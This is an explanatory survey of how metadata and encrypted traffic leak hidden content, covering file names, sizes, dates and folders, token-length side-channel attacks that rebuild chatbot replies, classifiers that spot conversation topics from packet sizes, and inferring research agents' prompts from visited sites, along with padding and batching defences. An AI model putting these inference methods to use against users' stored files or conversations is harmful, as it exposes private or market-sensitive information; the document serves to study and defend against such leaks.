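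Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, reach a similar limit for models that answer questions from company records. If job titles strongly predict salaries, no access rule can stop someone who sees the titles from guessing the salaries. They score an observer's success, with *G* possible answers, as

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\Pr[\text{right}] - 1/G}{1 - 1/G}$$

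An observer who does no better than picking at random scores 0, and one who is always right scores 1. In the four-document example, the listing gives an advantage of 1/3. The formula can overstate leakage when some answers are more common than others. If 80% of staff are in one of four salary bands, an observer who always names that band has an advantage of 0.73 without seeing anything.

An observation can also add more for someone who starts out knowing less. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, studied attackers who use a trained model to infer hidden facts about people in its training data. In one test, the attacker had to pick the 100 hospital records most likely to belong to Hispanic patients. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, the attacker was right 62% of the time without the model and 64% with full access to its internals. With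 only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%. The model leaked far more to the less informed attacker, even though that attacker was still less accurate. A low leakage figure can therefore mean that the secret was easy to guess without the model.

### Usable information

The measures above assume an observer who draws every conclusion that the evidence supports. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted messages to show why this is a problem. By Shannon's measure, an opponent's encrypted messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are close to useless to anyone else. Researchers who study side channels in encryption devices have a similar concern, that mutual information doesn't depend on the adversary's capabilities.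 CESCA Lab's *What is Perceived Information?* describes a 2011 alternative that measures what an adversary can extract with an imperfect model of the device.

Xu and colleagues define information relative to a set of predictors, 𝒱, that the observer is able to use. (This script letter has nothing to do with the vulnerability *V*.) A predictor *f* looks at the observation and assigns a probability to each possible secret. Its penalty is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the true answer. Giving the truth a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and giving it 1/100 costs 6.6 bits. The 𝒱-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the set can reach:

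$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid O) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[O](S)\right]$$

V-information is the amount by which the observation lowers that penalty, where ∅ stands for no observation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(O \to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid O)$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a more limited set, it measures only what that observer can use.

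The table compares three observers of a hypothetical set of folder listings from Finnish companies, half of which are preparing a deal. One folder contains "Yrityskauppa_luonnos.docx", which means "acquisition draft". The accuracy figures are invented, and each observer's confidence matches its accuracy.

| Observer | Right answers | Average penalty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only file extensions | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
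| Searches for a list of keywords | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Reads Finnish and knows how deals work | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The listings are the same in every row, so the entire difference comes from what each observer can do with the names. Without the listings, no observer can do better than answer "50%", which gives a loss of one bit. If one observer can use every method that another can, and more, the listings hold at least as much usable information for the more capable one. A company that judged its file names safe against a keyword search in 2020 therefore can't assume they are safe against a language model now.

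Under Shannon's theory, processing data never adds information about a secret, but V-information can increase with processing, since decrypting a message makes it usable. Similarly, an agent may make a listing easier to interpret by sorting it by date, converting the times to New York time and matching them to the board's calendar, without changing what the listing contains.

A more capable observer doesn't learn more from all metadata. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and content that looks random to that observer. It classes randomly generated keys and file paths as almost entirely random. If the company had named the workbook "a91f3c.bin", with letters and digits from a good random generator, a stronger model would learn no more from the name than a weaker one, though it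 could still use the size, date and folder.

The amount of information machines can use in a text can also change separately from the amount people can use. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured both in product descriptions on Etsy, an online marketplace. They trained one model to predict from the text whether GPT-5-mini would select or pass over a product, and another to predict this without the text. Descriptions from before ChatGPT's release held 0.645 bits of machine-usable information about that choice, and later ones held 0.143 bits more. For human readers, the estimated amount fell by 0.015 bits, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The study measured how predictable a reader's choice is, not whether the reader can uncover a hidden fact, so it is only indirect evidence about file listings. But it suggests that a person's failure to find anything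 new in a text is a poor guide to what a model would find.

### How to test a metadata-only tier

To test a metadata-only tier, the tester has to know what the hidden files contain. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) frames a similar problem as a game in which an adversary tries to infer a hidden property of a model's context from the model's harmless-looking outputs. A tester could adapt this to file storage by collecting folders from finished projects, with the owners' permission, and recording what each project was about. The model would then see only the file listings and estimate the probability that each project was a deal.

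The tester should pair each deal folder's listing with one for a routine folder from the same company, of similar age and with a similar number of files. Otherwise the model could score well just by associating large companies with deals. Invented listings are easier to obtain but may give misleading results. Someone who makes up a deal folder will tend to include the clues they expect a deal to leave, and a model that has learned the same associations will detect them. Real folders contain more uninformative names, such as "Book2_new.xlsx".

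Evaluators should also test the same model without the metadata, giving it only the background facts it would have in practice, such as the company's industry. Jayaraman and Evans found that many earlier results would not have held up under this kind of comparison. They tested four attacks for inferring people's race from a model trained on census data. Three were right 65% of the time or less, while always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time. The fourth was right 83% of the time, but predictions made without that model were right 82% of the time.

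Two further comparisons show whether a language model adds anything new. If a simple classifier that counts words such as "NDA" does equally well, then anyone with a basic script could already learn as much from the listings. If people do equally well, the company faces a familiar risk on a larger scale, since a model can read every folder. Human results are hard to interpret without details of how the testers obtained them. For a listing test, a passer-by with ten seconds and a corporate lawyer with an hour would produce very different baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Many benchmarks fall well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images and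 found that 52 had no human comparison, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit.

To find out which metadata is responsible, the tester can remove one field at a time and see how much usable information disappears. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, give formal versions of such tests. For file size, the information lost is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid O \text{ without size}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid O)$$

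A result near zero means that size adds almost nothing to the other fields, but size may still be revealing by itself. In the Heron listing, the folder path and the file names both point to a deal, so removing either one might barely change the model's answer. A tester who stopped there could conclude that neither matters. The tester therefore also needs to give the model each field alone. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Zhang and colleagues found that whole tweets held 0.649 bits of information about the label and the offensive words alone held 0.563.

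Calibration matters as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases where it assigns its answer a 90% probability, it is right about 90% of the time. Suppose two models both identify 90% of the folders correctly in a balanced test. One always assigns its answer 90%, and its average penalty is 0.47 bits. The other always assigns 99%, and its average penalty is 0.68 bits, because each wrong answer incurs a penalty of 6.6 bits. By this measure, the first model gets 0.53 bits from the listings and the second gets 0.32, although they are equally accurate. A tester should report accuracy too, since an overconfident model's guesses can still expose a deal.

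The model must not have seen the files, or descriptions of them, during training. Otherwise it may appear to infer an answer that it actually remembers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found overlap between training and test data in 57% of the papers it covered. In its own experiment with models that detect software flaws, adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised scores by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Old, publicly available corporate emails are therefore a poor choice for a listing test, and private folders created after the model's training ended are much better. If the model can search the web, the tester must also check whether it found a news story about the deal.

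Small tests often miss small leaks. With 100 listings, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a true rise to 55% would probably go unnoticed. With 1,000 listings, the margin is about 3 points. An average can also hide a few very revealing folders, as in Smith's program A, so the tester should check the most confident correct guesses individually.

Even a large test gives only a lower bound on leakage. The adversary in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* saw only a model's sampled text, so its success rate is a minimum for what someone with access to the model's internals could extract. Similarly, a model that fails to spot deals in a listing may do better with different instructions, more background knowledge or more time, and a newer model may also succeed. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it gave the agent a new model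 or access to more sources.

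## What do names, sizes, dates and folders reveal about stored files?

Between 2016 and 2019, several research teams ran tests close to the one that a metadata-only tier needs. They used metadata to predict broad properties of a file, such as its topic, whether it held sensitive data or whether it was malicious, then compared the predictions with labels based on the file's contents. None of the tests measured how often an observer could work out a specific fact, such as a price. They also predate current language models, so they can't show how much a current model would infer, but they do show which fields carry information and why.

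### File names

People name files so that they and their colleagues can find them again, so a useful name usually describes the contents. In a real case that resembles Project Heron, the SEC, the US securities regulator, filed a 2011 complaint accusing Matthew Kluger, a lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, of learning about clients' deals from the titles in the firm's document system. He allegedly looked for board resolutions, press releases and merger agreements, because their titles showed which companies were about to merge. He often didn't open the documents because he believed that opening them would leave a record. The complaint lists eleven deals that he leaked, and says an accomplice made over \$31 million by trading ahead of nine of them. Kluger and two co-defendants later agreed to a \$33 million settlement, according to the ABA Journal's *Onetime BigLaw Associate, 2 Co-Defendants Part of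 $33M Insider-Trading Settlement*.

The ABA Journal's *BigLaw Attorney in Insider-Trade Case Didn't Open Firm Docs* reports that Wilson Sonsini used code names on sensitive documents, but prosecutors said Kluger could still tell from the titles when a deal was coming. Commenting on the case in *Insider Attack Against M&A Information in Document Titles* (2011), the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out that people title documents to make them easy to find, not to conceal anything, and that code names are often easy to work out. A single careless title that includes both the code name and the client's real name reveals who the client is.

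Kluger specialized in mergers and could search the whole system, so he was an unusually capable observer. The complaint also lists only the deals he got right, so it doesn't show how often a title misled him.

Harkous and colleagues measured what file names reveal about ordinary people. They studied 200 Google Drive users who had signed in to the team's privacy app and had at least ten text files each. For each user, they stripped the extensions and punctuation from the file names and joined the names into one list. They ran the list through a commercial text-analysis service, which returned general topics, specific topics and "concepts" (descriptive tags). They separately analysed the contents of each user's files and checked how many of the labels from the names also appeared among the top labels from the contents.

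| Kind of label | Example | Most labels taken from names | Labels taken from contents | Share of name labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General topic | finance | 3 | 5 | 0.78 |
| Specific topic | venture capital | 3 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Concept | automotive industry | 5 | 20 | 0.31 |

The third figure probably understates what the names revealed, because a concept counted as wrong unless the same label appeared in the contents. Harkous and colleagues noticed that many of the concepts counted as wrong were close in meaning to a label that did appear.

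The first figure is harder to interpret without a baseline. If there were 25 general topics, all equally common, a topic picked at random would match one of a user's top five 20% of the time. But because some topics are much more common than others, someone who guessed the same three popular topics for every user might score well above 20% without reading any file names. The scores also describe a person's files as a whole. A user whose file names suggest an interest in finance may have hundreds of documents about it, and the study doesn't show what each one specifically covers.

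File names can also reveal things that nobody meant to describe. In *Would a File by Any Other Name Seem as Malicious?* (2019), Nguyen, Raff and Sant-Miller trained a neural network to recognize malicious Windows programs from their file names alone. It correctly classified about 94% of roughly 183,000 test files, 54% of which were harmless. Given a random malicious file and a random harmless one, it rated the malicious file as more suspicious 98.5% of the time.

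Some of the names came from files uploaded to a virus-scanning site, and the uploaders might have added words such as "virus" themselves. The team therefore removed every name containing "vir", "mal" or "hack" before training. To check whether the network had just memorized names, they compared it with a look-up that recognized only names from the training data. The look-up caught 23% of the malicious files, while the network caught 93%.

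The network had learned naming habits. For example, one group of malicious programs posed as backup software and put a random string of letters at the start of each name. In an access tier, if a company replaces descriptive names with random ones only for its secret files, the random names can therefore reveal which files are secret.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their data as relatively easy, since software that examined the files' contents scored 0.99, compared with 0.95 when it used the names alone. Adding the names to the contents made the result slightly worse. A file name appears to roughly repeat information already in the file, so it is most useful to an observer who can't open the file.

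### Exact sizes

A file's size gives only a vague idea of what an unfamiliar document contains. But an observer who has a collection of known files can use an exact size to identify one of them.

Suppose an observer has 10,000 known files, with sizes spread evenly over a million possible values. The chance that a particular file shares its size with none of the other 9,999 is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{9{,}999} \approx 0.99$$

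About 99% of the files therefore have a size that no other file shares. If the observer knows that a hidden file is one of the 10,000, the file's size will nearly always identify it. The share of files with a unique size falls as the collection grows, and would be about 37% with a million known files.

The sizes of stored items are unevenly distributed. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018) counted the items with a unique size in four real collections.

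| Collection | Items | Share with a unique size |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos | 191,250 | 87% |
| Ubuntu software packages | 56,517 | 83% |
| Websites, counting everything a page loads | 2,627 | 68% |
| Files in ten colleagues' home folders | 3,027,460 | 45% |

The home folders have the lowest share of files with a unique size, probably because they contain many small settings files and copies of the same file. Even so, nearly half of three million files had a unique size. Ordinary encryption barely changes these figures, because it rounds sizes up only to small blocks. An eavesdropper could therefore work out which software updates a computer had downloaded, and so which of its programs still had known security flaws.

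These figures assume that the hidden file is in the collection. If it isn't, its size may still match a known file by coincidence, which happens about 1% of the time in the example with 10,000 known files. Suppose a company stores 100,000 files, and only 100 of them are in the observer's collection. All 100 will match, but so will about 1,000 others, so only about one match in eleven will be right. Matches for several files together are much stronger evidence. If a folder holds three unrelated files, the chance that all three match by coincidence is about one in a million.

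Encrypted backups can expose a sequence of sizes for each file. To save space, many backup programs cut files into chunks and store identical chunks only once. They choose where to cut based on the file's contents, so if someone adds a sentence on page one, the cuts in the rest of the document stay in the same places and the program saves only the chunk that changed. But the same document always produces the same series of chunk lengths, which encryption doesn't hide. An observer with a copy of a document can cut it up the same way and look for the same series in the backup.

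Some backup services try to prevent this by mixing a secret key into the rule that decides where to cut files. *Breaking and Fixing Content-Defined Chunking* (Truong, Merz and colleagues, 2025) describes efficient ways to recover the keys used by real systems. *Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking* (Alexeev, Percival and Zhang, 2025) also shows how to extract these secret settings. According to the documentation for BorgBackup, an open-source backup program, this is possible because the usual cutting rules are simple algebraic functions of the key, so each cut an observer sees gives them another equation to solve for it.

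If a system encrypts identical chunks identically, an observer can also infer their content by counting how often each one appears and comparing the counts with those in known data, as codebreakers do with letters in a cipher. *Information Leakage in Encrypted Deduplication* (2019) combined these counts with the chunks' sizes and the tendency of neighbouring chunks to stay together from one backup to the next. In tests on real and synthetic backups, this was enough to infer the content of a significant fraction of the chunks.

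### Dates

Hundreds of timestamps can together reveal a person's working hours, although a single one reveals little. Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues (2018), in *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?*, studied when programmers saved changes in 86 open-source projects and at one Finnish company. Activity rose in the morning, dipped at lunch and declined from 4 p.m. onward. At the Finnish company the lunch dip came at 11 a.m. instead of noon, and staff confirmed that they ate then.

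Among the 1,108 most active programmers, 66% worked office hours. The rest worked mostly from noon to midnight, including on weekends. Claes and colleagues conclude that detecting stress from timestamps requires first establishing what is normal for each person.

The Heron workbook was last changed at either 02:13 on Saturday or 21:13 on Friday. That suggests a deadline if the analyst's other 400 files were all changed between nine and six, but it means almost nothing if the analyst often works late. An agent with metadata-only access can make that comparison, since Google Drive shows who last changed each file and when. A manager could use the same dates to monitor staff. Burkert, Ansohn McDougall and Federrath (2022) argue in *Data Minimisation Potential for Timestamps in Git* that workplace software records activity in excessive detail, and that timestamps make such monitoring easier.

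In *Global analysis of drive file times* (2010), Rowe and Garfinkel tried to characterize the owners of 1,012 second-hand drives and memory cards from the dates of 5.6 million files, without examining their contents. They sorted the drives into fourteen patterns of use, such as a business active in the evening or a home user active at night. The dates on one drive from Mexico showed a Monday-to-Friday work week with lunch breaks and some work on Saturday mornings.

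Most of the dates were useless for this purpose. About 434,000 files had default dates, such as 1 January 1970, which many computers treat as zero. About half of all files had appeared in large bursts, as happens when someone installs software. Two-thirds of the last-access times fell within ten seconds of the hour because the operating system had rounded them. After Rowe and Garfinkel set aside the default dates and the bursts, about a tenth of the files remained.

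The order of a file's dates can show where it came from. In 36% of the files, the modification date was earlier than the creation date. This happens when someone copies a file from elsewhere, because the copy gets a new creation date and keeps its old modification date. On a Windows drive, dates in this order on "Heron_NDA_signed.pdf" would suggest that somebody had supplied the document from outside the folder.

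Different Windows programs leave different patterns in a file's dates. ERCIM News' *Timestamp patterns in Windows forensics* describes a project that used these patterns to link files to particular applications. The same method detected forged dates in all but one case.

An ordinary listing shows only a file's most recent change. *Detecting data theft using stochastic forensics* (2011) adds that file-date timelines can't distinguish copying a file from opening it for another reason. But an agent that lists a folder every night can build a fuller history. After a month, its listings would show on which days the Heron workbook had changed, how much it had grown and when each new version had appeared.

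### People

The names of a file's owner and editors can be as revealing as its title. A spreadsheet that the finance director shares with an outside lawyer probably has a different purpose from one she shares with the office manager. Harkous and colleagues asked people to decide whether an app's permissions were acceptable. When people saw a copy of Google's standard permission screen, they accepted 39% of the time. When the screen also showed the people they collaborated with most, which an app can work out from metadata alone, they accepted 13% of the time.

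Documents can also contain their own metadata. Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021), in *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, collected 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies. A third of the files contained their creator's name, and three-quarters contained the name of the software used to create them. By comparing files from different years, the researchers found an employee who hadn't updated that software in five years, which would make them an attractive target for hackers. A program normally has to open a PDF to read these fields. A metadata-only tier therefore withholds them unless the storage system copies them into its own records, as Google Drive does with the coordinates in photographs.

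### Predicting which files are sensitive

In *StackInsights*, Qiao, Bathen and colleagues (2017) at IBM tried to predict which files were sensitive by using their names, folders, sizes and dates together. They wanted to help companies decide which files they could safely move to a public cloud service. They turned to metadata because scanning the contents of 228,000 files took more than 30 hours.

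Researchers first scanned a sample of files from one company's storage and labelled 114,854 of them, of which 57.65% were sensitive. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict these labels from the words in each file's name, its extension, its folder, two measures of its size and the gaps between its dates. On files held back from training, it was right 90% of the time, compared with the 58% it would have scored by calling every file sensitive. At a second data centre, a forest trained on 39,571 files was right 87% of the time, against a baseline of 54%. The first forest took 112 minutes to classify another 3.9 million files.

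The team's software called a file sensitive only if it contained an email address, a phone number, a US social security number, a credit card number or a word from a chosen list. A lunch invitation with a phone number at the bottom would count, but the Heron valuation might not if it contained only figures and unlisted words. The forest had therefore learned which kinds of file tend to contain such patterns, and these aren't necessarily the files that would do harm if they leaked.

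It also learned from thousands of files that were on the same storage system as the test files and whose contents the team had already scanned. An agent that can only list files has no such examples and has to rely on general knowledge of how people name and organize documents.

Qiao and colleagues ranked the clues by how much each revealed about the label. At the first site, the top ten were four file extensions, both measures of size, all three gaps between dates, and the word "feature" in the name. File extensions help because a spreadsheet is more likely than a program's settings file to hold a list of customers. Of the top 500 clues, 416 were words from file names and none were folders.

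The method may explain why folders ranked low. The forest treated each of 788 folders as a separate clue, and a folder that holds 1% of the files can't reveal much about the whole collection, even if everything inside it is sensitive. The team also kept only the top two levels of each folder path, so "Board/2026-11/Project Heron" would have become "Board/2026-11". The ranking doesn't show how much accuracy the forest would have lost without any folders. Qiao and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that one folder can contain both sensitive and harmless files.

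Other evidence suggests that folders can matter a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a parallel study in which adding file paths to information from the files' contents improved malware detection. The work on unique file sizes points out that hiding a file's metadata is useless if its location reveals everything. Its example is a folder called ".ssh", where many computers keep the keys for logging in to other machines. Anyone who sees a file there can guess what it is for, whatever its name.

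### Combining the fields in Project Heron

The Heron clues mean more together than apart, and some invented figures show how quickly they add up. Suppose one board folder in twenty concerns a deal, so the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that a code name is three times as common in deal folders as in other board folders, a signed NDA five times, a valuation four times and a retention pool ten times. If the clues are independent, the observer can multiply the odds by each figure in turn:

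$$\frac{1}{19} \times 3 \times 5 \times 4 \times 10 = \frac{600}{19}$$

Odds of 600 to 19 mean a 97% chance of a deal, although no single clue would have raised the chance above about 34%.

The clues are not fully independent, so an observer who multiplies them as if they were will be overconfident. A company setting up a staff share scheme, for example, may also need both a valuation and a retention pool, so the two will appear together without a deal more often than independence would imply. If the pair is only 12 times as common in deal folders as in others, instead of 40 times, the odds fall to 180 to 19, or 90%.

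The workbook's size hardly changes these odds, because a spreadsheet about almost anything could be 1,000,003 bytes. The dates are better evidence of a deal's timing than of whether there is a deal. In one of Kluger's cases, Adobe's purchase of the software company Omniture, the two companies had signed NDAs by 24 August 2009 and announced the deal on 15 September. Omniture's shares then rose by 26%. Someone who had seen the title of a signed NDA in August could have bought shares three weeks before the announcement.

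The listing doesn't name the other party to Project Heron, but one more file could reveal it. Suppose the folder also held "background.pdf", at 4,718,233 bytes, and a rival's public annual report was exactly the same size. A coincidental match would be unlikely even if the observer had compared the file's size with those of 10,000 public reports, and a matching checksum would confirm that the two files were the same. The observer would then have good reason to think the rival was the other party.

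## What do sizes and timing reveal about encrypted conversations?

An eavesdropper on an encrypted chatbot conversation can see the sizes of hundreds of packets, in order, and the time of each, whereas a stored file has only one size. This is the best-measured case of inferring hidden text from size and timing, because researchers can hold the conversations themselves, record the encrypted traffic and check every guess against the real text.

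Chatbots usually send their replies over TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". TLS makes the words unreadable to anyone in between but barely changes their length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as

$$\text{size(encrypted)} = \text{size(original)} + C$$

where *C* is a small constant. If one message is five characters longer than another, it is still five characters longer after encryption. An eavesdropper can also record when each packet, or small unit of network data, goes past. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, an employer, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

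### Rebuilding replies from word lengths

A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, usually with the space before it. Most services stream the reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading at once. If each token travels in its own message, the size of the message reveals the length of the token. Some services resend the whole reply so far with each new token, in which case the growth from one message to the next reveals the new token's length.

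*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) uses the reply "I need more details about your rash." as an example. Its token lengths, counting the spaces, are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1. These lengths don't determine the wording, since "some" fits as well as "more". Even a sentence like "She has a ____ and a _____", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, has nearly 800,000 possible completions. On a page from Ben-Gurion University, Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, compares recovering the text to solving a paragraph-long Wheel of Fortune puzzle with no letters showing.

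A chatbot would never write most of those completions. The team trained a language model on about 550,000 replies from GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, to turn a series of lengths into likely text. For each sentence after the first, they also gave the model its own guess at the previous one, because a sentence about how to apply a cream is probably followed by another about the cream. They then tested it on 10,000 other English replies.

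| Part of the reply | Topic recovered | Very close in meaning | Every character right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| First two sentences | 37.9% | 13.6% | 0.9% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

These figures come from a March 2024 draft, whose summary gives rates of 29% for accurate reconstruction and 55% for identifying the topic. Weiss and colleagues give 27% and 53% in the version published that August. According to the draft's detailed results, both pairs of rates apply only to the first sentences of replies. For whole replies, the attacker nearly always gets much of the text wrong.

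First sentences are easier to reconstruct because chatbots open with stock phrases and often repeat the question. The repetition also makes them the most useful part to an eavesdropper. For example, the model perfectly reconstructed the first sentence "The most common signs and symptoms of depression in young adults include:", which reveals what the user asked.

The researchers generously counted a topic as recovered if the guess scored above 0.5 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, a threshold they chose by judgement. In one success, a reply about alcohol damaging the liver was guessed to be about alcohol disturbing sleep. In another, foods for mental focus became foods for weight loss. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol or diet, but would be wrong about the user's concern.

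The results also depended heavily on the training data. When the team trained the same kind of model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies, its success rate on first sentences fell from 54.5% to 5%. GPT-4, given the lengths and an explanation of the task, had a success rate of 0.07%. But an attacker can easily get suitable data by subscribing to the service and asking it questions, and chatbots' replies are similar enough that a model trained on one chatbot can work on another. The model trained on GPT-4's replies recovered the topic of 41% of first sentences from Microsoft's Copilot at quiet times and 30% at busy times, when the service grouped more tokens together. Across the four live services the team tested, the rate ranged from 18% to 53%.

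### Spotting a rare topic

An eavesdropper may not need the text of a conversation. A government looking for dissidents, for example, may only want to know who is discussing a particular subject. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether packet sizes and timing could reveal this for 28 models from a range of providers.

Their target topic was whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and asked every chatbot each version 100 times. For comparison, they asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the target conversations from the unrelated ones, and tested them on wordings of the target question not used in training.

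Recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of conversations it flags that are targets. McDonald and Bar Or combine them into one score, on which a perfect classifier gets 100% and random guessing gets about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. It scored between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models, and between 71% and 78% for Amazon's Nova models. Sizes alone were usually enough, while timing alone was much weaker, averaging about 70%.

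These tests contained nearly as many target conversations as ordinary ones, which real traffic never would. If there are *N* ordinary conversations for each target conversation, and the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of the ordinary ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{recall} + N f}$$

Suppose a classifier catches half of the target conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If target conversations are as common as other conversations, 98% of its alarms are correct, but if there are 10,000 other conversations for each target one, only about one alarm in 200 is correct.

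McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio of 10,000 to 1. For 17 models, precision was still 100% when the classifier caught a fifth of the target conversations, and for eight of these, even when it caught half. An observer with such results in practice could pick out a target conversation from 10,000 others and almost never accuse the wrong person.

The test was too small to establish that. For several models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% as recall rises from 20% to 50%. By the formula above, a single false alarm among about 2,350 ordinary conversations would lower precision to 10.5%. So the 100% figure seems to reflect a sample of roughly that size with no false alarms. A sample that small can't rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 780. At that rate, only 1.5% of alarms would be right when the classifier catches a fifth of its targets. McDonald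 and Bar Or recommend interpreting the projections conservatively.

The comparison questions were also an easy contrast because they covered topics as varied as rainbows and coding courses. The test therefore doesn't show whether a classifier could distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion, which might get a reply of similar length and structure.

Other factors favour the eavesdropper. In a larger experiment with one model, the classifiers kept improving as their training data grew. Someone watching a network can also see many conversations from the same person, and five alarms for that person in a week would be much harder to explain as chance than a single alarm. An agency that only wants a list of people to investigate further may accept alarms that are usually wrong.

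### Padding, batching and dummy packets

Weiss and colleagues proposed three fixes. Padding adds filler of random length to each message, so its size no longer matches the token's length. Batching sends several tokens at once, so an eavesdropper sees only their combined length. The service can also wait and send the complete reply, which hides every individual length but leaves the user with nothing to read until the reply is finished. Of 15 services the team examined, ten exposed token lengths, and three more might have. The exceptions were Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot.

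Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, added random padding to its AI products in March 2024 in response to this work. McDonald and Bar Or began reporting their own findings to providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. All of the *Whisper Leak* results predate these fixes.

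McDonald and Bar Or also tested padding, batching and a third defence, dummy packets, which are fake messages sent at random moments among the real ones. The table gives the classifier's combined score for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly exposed and hard to protect.

| Defence | Provider | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
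| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

When the topic is rare, a fall of four or five points in the classifier's score can make a large difference. Without any defence, the classifier scored 98.6% on GPT-4o mini when OpenAI ran the model and 93.4% when Microsoft did. If other conversations outnumbered target conversations 10,000 to one and the classifier caught a tenth of the targets, its projected precision was 100% for OpenAI and 2.3% for Microsoft. McDonald and Bar Or therefore judge that Microsoft's padding probably removes the practical risk from present methods, though better methods could bring it back. Padding does not hide timing, and the total size of a long reply is still apparent despite the random filler.

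In simulations, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Results were mixed for real services that already grouped their tokens. The attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about four tokens at a time, and 84% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18. It scored only 78% against Amazon's Nova Pro, which seemed to send its tokens one by one. Something besides batching must have protected Nova Pro, but the study doesn't identify it.

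Each defence has a drawback. Padding uses more bandwidth, and batching makes the reply arrive in bursts. Dummy packets keep the reply smooth but double or triple the traffic. The strongest defence would be to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, even when the model is producing no output, but that is slow and wasteful.

### The websites an agent visits

Running a model on your own computer keeps the conversation off the network, but another program on the same machine might still recover the text. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt replies from traces in the processor's short-term memory. And if the local model is an agent that searches the web, outsiders can see which sites it visits.

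*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer a question by consulting many websites, typically 70 to 140 per question. Encryption hides the pages an agent opens, but an internet provider can usually still see each site's domain name, such as "wikipedia.org". The researchers gave a language model the list of sites visited for each of 20 unseen questions, along with five worked examples from other questions, and asked it to reconstruct what the user had typed.

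Their headline result is that the attack recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the prompts. This figure is based on how closely the reconstructions matched the prompts, not on how many prompts were recovered. A second language model graded each reconstruction from 0 to 1 on several points. The average grade was 0.77 for describing the same task and 0.735 for needing the same kind of source, but only 0.52 for matching the specific subject. For instance, the researchers would count a question about work visas across southern Europe as a successful reconstruction of a request to compare Italy's and Spain's visas for remote workers.

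When the attacker could see only 2% of the sites, or one or two per question, the grades were still 0.345 for task and 0.41 for source. The task grade was also lower, at about 0.55, for two other agents that left sparser or noisier trails. Adding the time of each visit did not consistently improve the grades, so nearly all the information came from the names of the sites.

If the board's staff used such an agent to research the Project Heron deal, their internet provider might see it visit a rival's investor pages, a database of company filings and several sites on takeover law. The names of those sites could identify the other party, which the folder listing didn't do.

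Jeong and colleagues also tested whether a week of browsing reveals a user's traits. They had a language model write a week of questions for each of several invented people, who were described by 32 traits each, and work five of those traits into the questions. The attacker then guessed all 32 traits from the sites visited. In the best case, 19 of the guesses scored above 0.7 out of 1 for accuracy, though 12 to 14 was more typical. With three sessions instead of seven, usually 6 to 10 guesses scored that high.

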